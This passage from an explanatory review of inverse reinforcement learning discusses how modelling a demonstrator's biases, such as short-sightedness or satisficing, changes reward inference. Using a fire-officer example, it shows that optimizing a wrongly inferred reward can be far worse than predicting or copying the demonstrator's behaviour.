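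*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) gives a similar result for learning from people's preferences when the learner must estimate a hidden situation with an imperfect model. The bias shrinks with the square root of the average error in those estimates, so cutting that error to a quarter roughly halves the bias. This proof also relies on a curvature condition.

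### Irrational people can reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that departures from rationality can help an observer infer goals if the observer models them correctly. They simulated a rational planner and changed one part of its calculation at a time. Some of the resulting demonstrators chose partly at random, overestimated their control over events, or were too optimistic or pessimistic. Others disliked losses more than they liked gains, cared mainly about the best moment of an experience, or were short-sighted in one of three ways.

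The study tested these demonstrators in 20 randomly generated environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. The observer saw up to 30 steps of behavior, knew exactly which bias the demonstrator had, and applied Bayes' rule. With enough data, every type of bias except loss aversion had some setting that let the observer infer the rewards better than from a perfectly rational demonstrator. A particular degree of optimism helped most.

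Rational people with different goals often do the same thing. In a driving simulation, a driver had to merge into traffic, and an observer tried to infer her goals, including how much she cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their goals. Those who planned only three or five steps ahead usually did too, but they swung off the road to overtake if they cared a great deal about speed.

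| Steps the driver planned ahead | Information gained about her goals (at most 1.39) | Similarity of inferred to true rewards (at most 1) | Score from optimizing the inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The information figures come from one inference method, and the last two columns come from another. Both methods learned much more from the short-sighted drivers. The bottom row shows that badly wrong rewards can still produce fairly good driving in the same task.

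Chan and colleagues had the observer treat every demonstrator as noisy-rational with β = 10. The resulting inferences were so poor that the observer would have done better to ignore the behavior and keep its initial beliefs. In one maze, a short-sighted demonstrator headed for a nearby reward because she could not see as far as a distant one. The observer took this as evidence that the distant reward was not much larger. Knowing the type of bias, even without its strength, was often enough to make the inferences much better. Even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness gave better inferences than assuming noise.

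None of the simulated people satisficed, but the same reasoning applies to satisficers. Suppose an officer thinks of the front door first and accepts anything worth at least 7. The side door is worth 10, and the observer wants to know whether the front door is worth 8 to her or only 5. If she always chose the best option, she would use the side door in either case, and the observer couldn't tell which value was right. Because she satisfices, she uses the front door if it is worth 8 and goes on to the side door if it is worth 5, so the observer can tell from a single fire. An observer who treats her as merely noisy loses this advantage.

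To benefit, an observer has to know the expert's threshold and the order in which options occur to her. A roughly correct threshold might be enough, judging by the results on the strength of a bias. A wrong order is more serious because it changes which options he thinks she rejected, which can badly mislead him, as in the example of the rope at the overpass.

### Predicting, copying and optimizing

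The damage from a wrong model depends on how the observer uses the inferred goals. The officer in the earlier example values a plan by the minutes it saves, minus w minutes for each percentage point of risk to her crew. At a familiar kind of building, the front door saves 12 minutes and carries 4 points of risk, while the side door saves 9 minutes and carries 1 point. If her true w is 2, the front door is worth 4 to her and the side door is worth 7. Out of habit, she uses the front door without thinking of the side door.

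An observer who assumes that the officer compared the two doors will conclude that 12 − 4w is at least 9 − w, so w is at most 1. Suppose he settles on 0.5, and a machine using his estimate later finds a way in through the roof that would save 25 minutes at 25 points of risk. The machine would value the roof at 25 − 0.5 × 25 = 12.5, more than either door, although by the officer's own values, with w at 2, it is worth 25 − 2 × 25 = −25.

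| Use of the observer's model | What happens | Loss to the officer, compared with the side door |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting her next entry at such a building | He correctly predicts the front door | None from the prediction |
| Copying her | The machine uses the front door | 3 points |
| Optimizing the inferred reward | The machine goes in through the roof | 32 points |

The wrong goals didn't harm prediction because they led to the right action in the cases that mattered. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a general version of this result, where the error in the learned behavior is at most a multiple of how badly the model fits, plus terms that shrink as the data grow. But a good fit in familiar cases doesn't ensure accurate predictions if the building changes. If fire blocks the front door, the observer will have to predict what the expert thinks of next.

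A machine that copies an expert reproduces her mistakes along with whatever made her actions workable. Skalse and Abate note that when people use IRL only to imitate, the inferred rewards don't have to match the demonstrator's real goals. But a copy is little help in situations the expert never demonstrated.

Optimization is riskier because the machine searches for whatever scores highest under the inferred reward, and an option may score highly because the estimate is wrong about it. The officer never had to consider a 25 percent chance of serious injury, so the data did not show how strongly she would object to one. The more options the machine can find beyond those experts think of, the more likely it is to find one like this. Hong and colleagues decline to give any limit on how badly a machine could perform in an unknown environment, because some environments will magnify even a small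 difference between the inferred and true rewards.

Skalse and Abate recommend examining inferred rewards carefully before using them, combining IRL with other data, and using methods that allow for the reward being wrong. In the example, showing the officer the plan for the roof would be enough.

### Tests on people with known goals

A direct test would require demonstrators whose goals are known independently of their behavior. Chan and colleagues explain that they used simulated people because real people's reports of their own reward functions may be subject to the same biases as their behavior, which would leave researchers with nothing reliable to check their inferences against.

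Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the goal. They had ten people, including members of their own lab, play the landing game with the pad in one of three places. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumed they were flying competently would infer the wrong location for the pad.

The researchers trained a program to imitate the ten players' combined flights and used it as the demonstrator. They then gave the observer a series of models of the demonstrator, starting with a near-optimal pilot and mixing in more and more of the program's own behavior. The inferred location of the pad became steadily more accurate. Some improvement was almost certain because the final model was the demonstrator itself, but the error fell gradually, with no sign that a nearly correct model could lead to a badly wrong inference.

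These players were not experts, and the only unknown was a location. None of the studies in this section tests reward inference on experienced professionals whose goals the researchers knew independently. The tennis study comes close, but its researchers assumed the players' goal instead of inferring it. Chess would allow a stricter test, because an observer who didn't know how the rules define winning could try to infer it from masters' moves. Success in chess would still be little evidence that the method works for fire commanders, because no rulebook defines their trade-offs.
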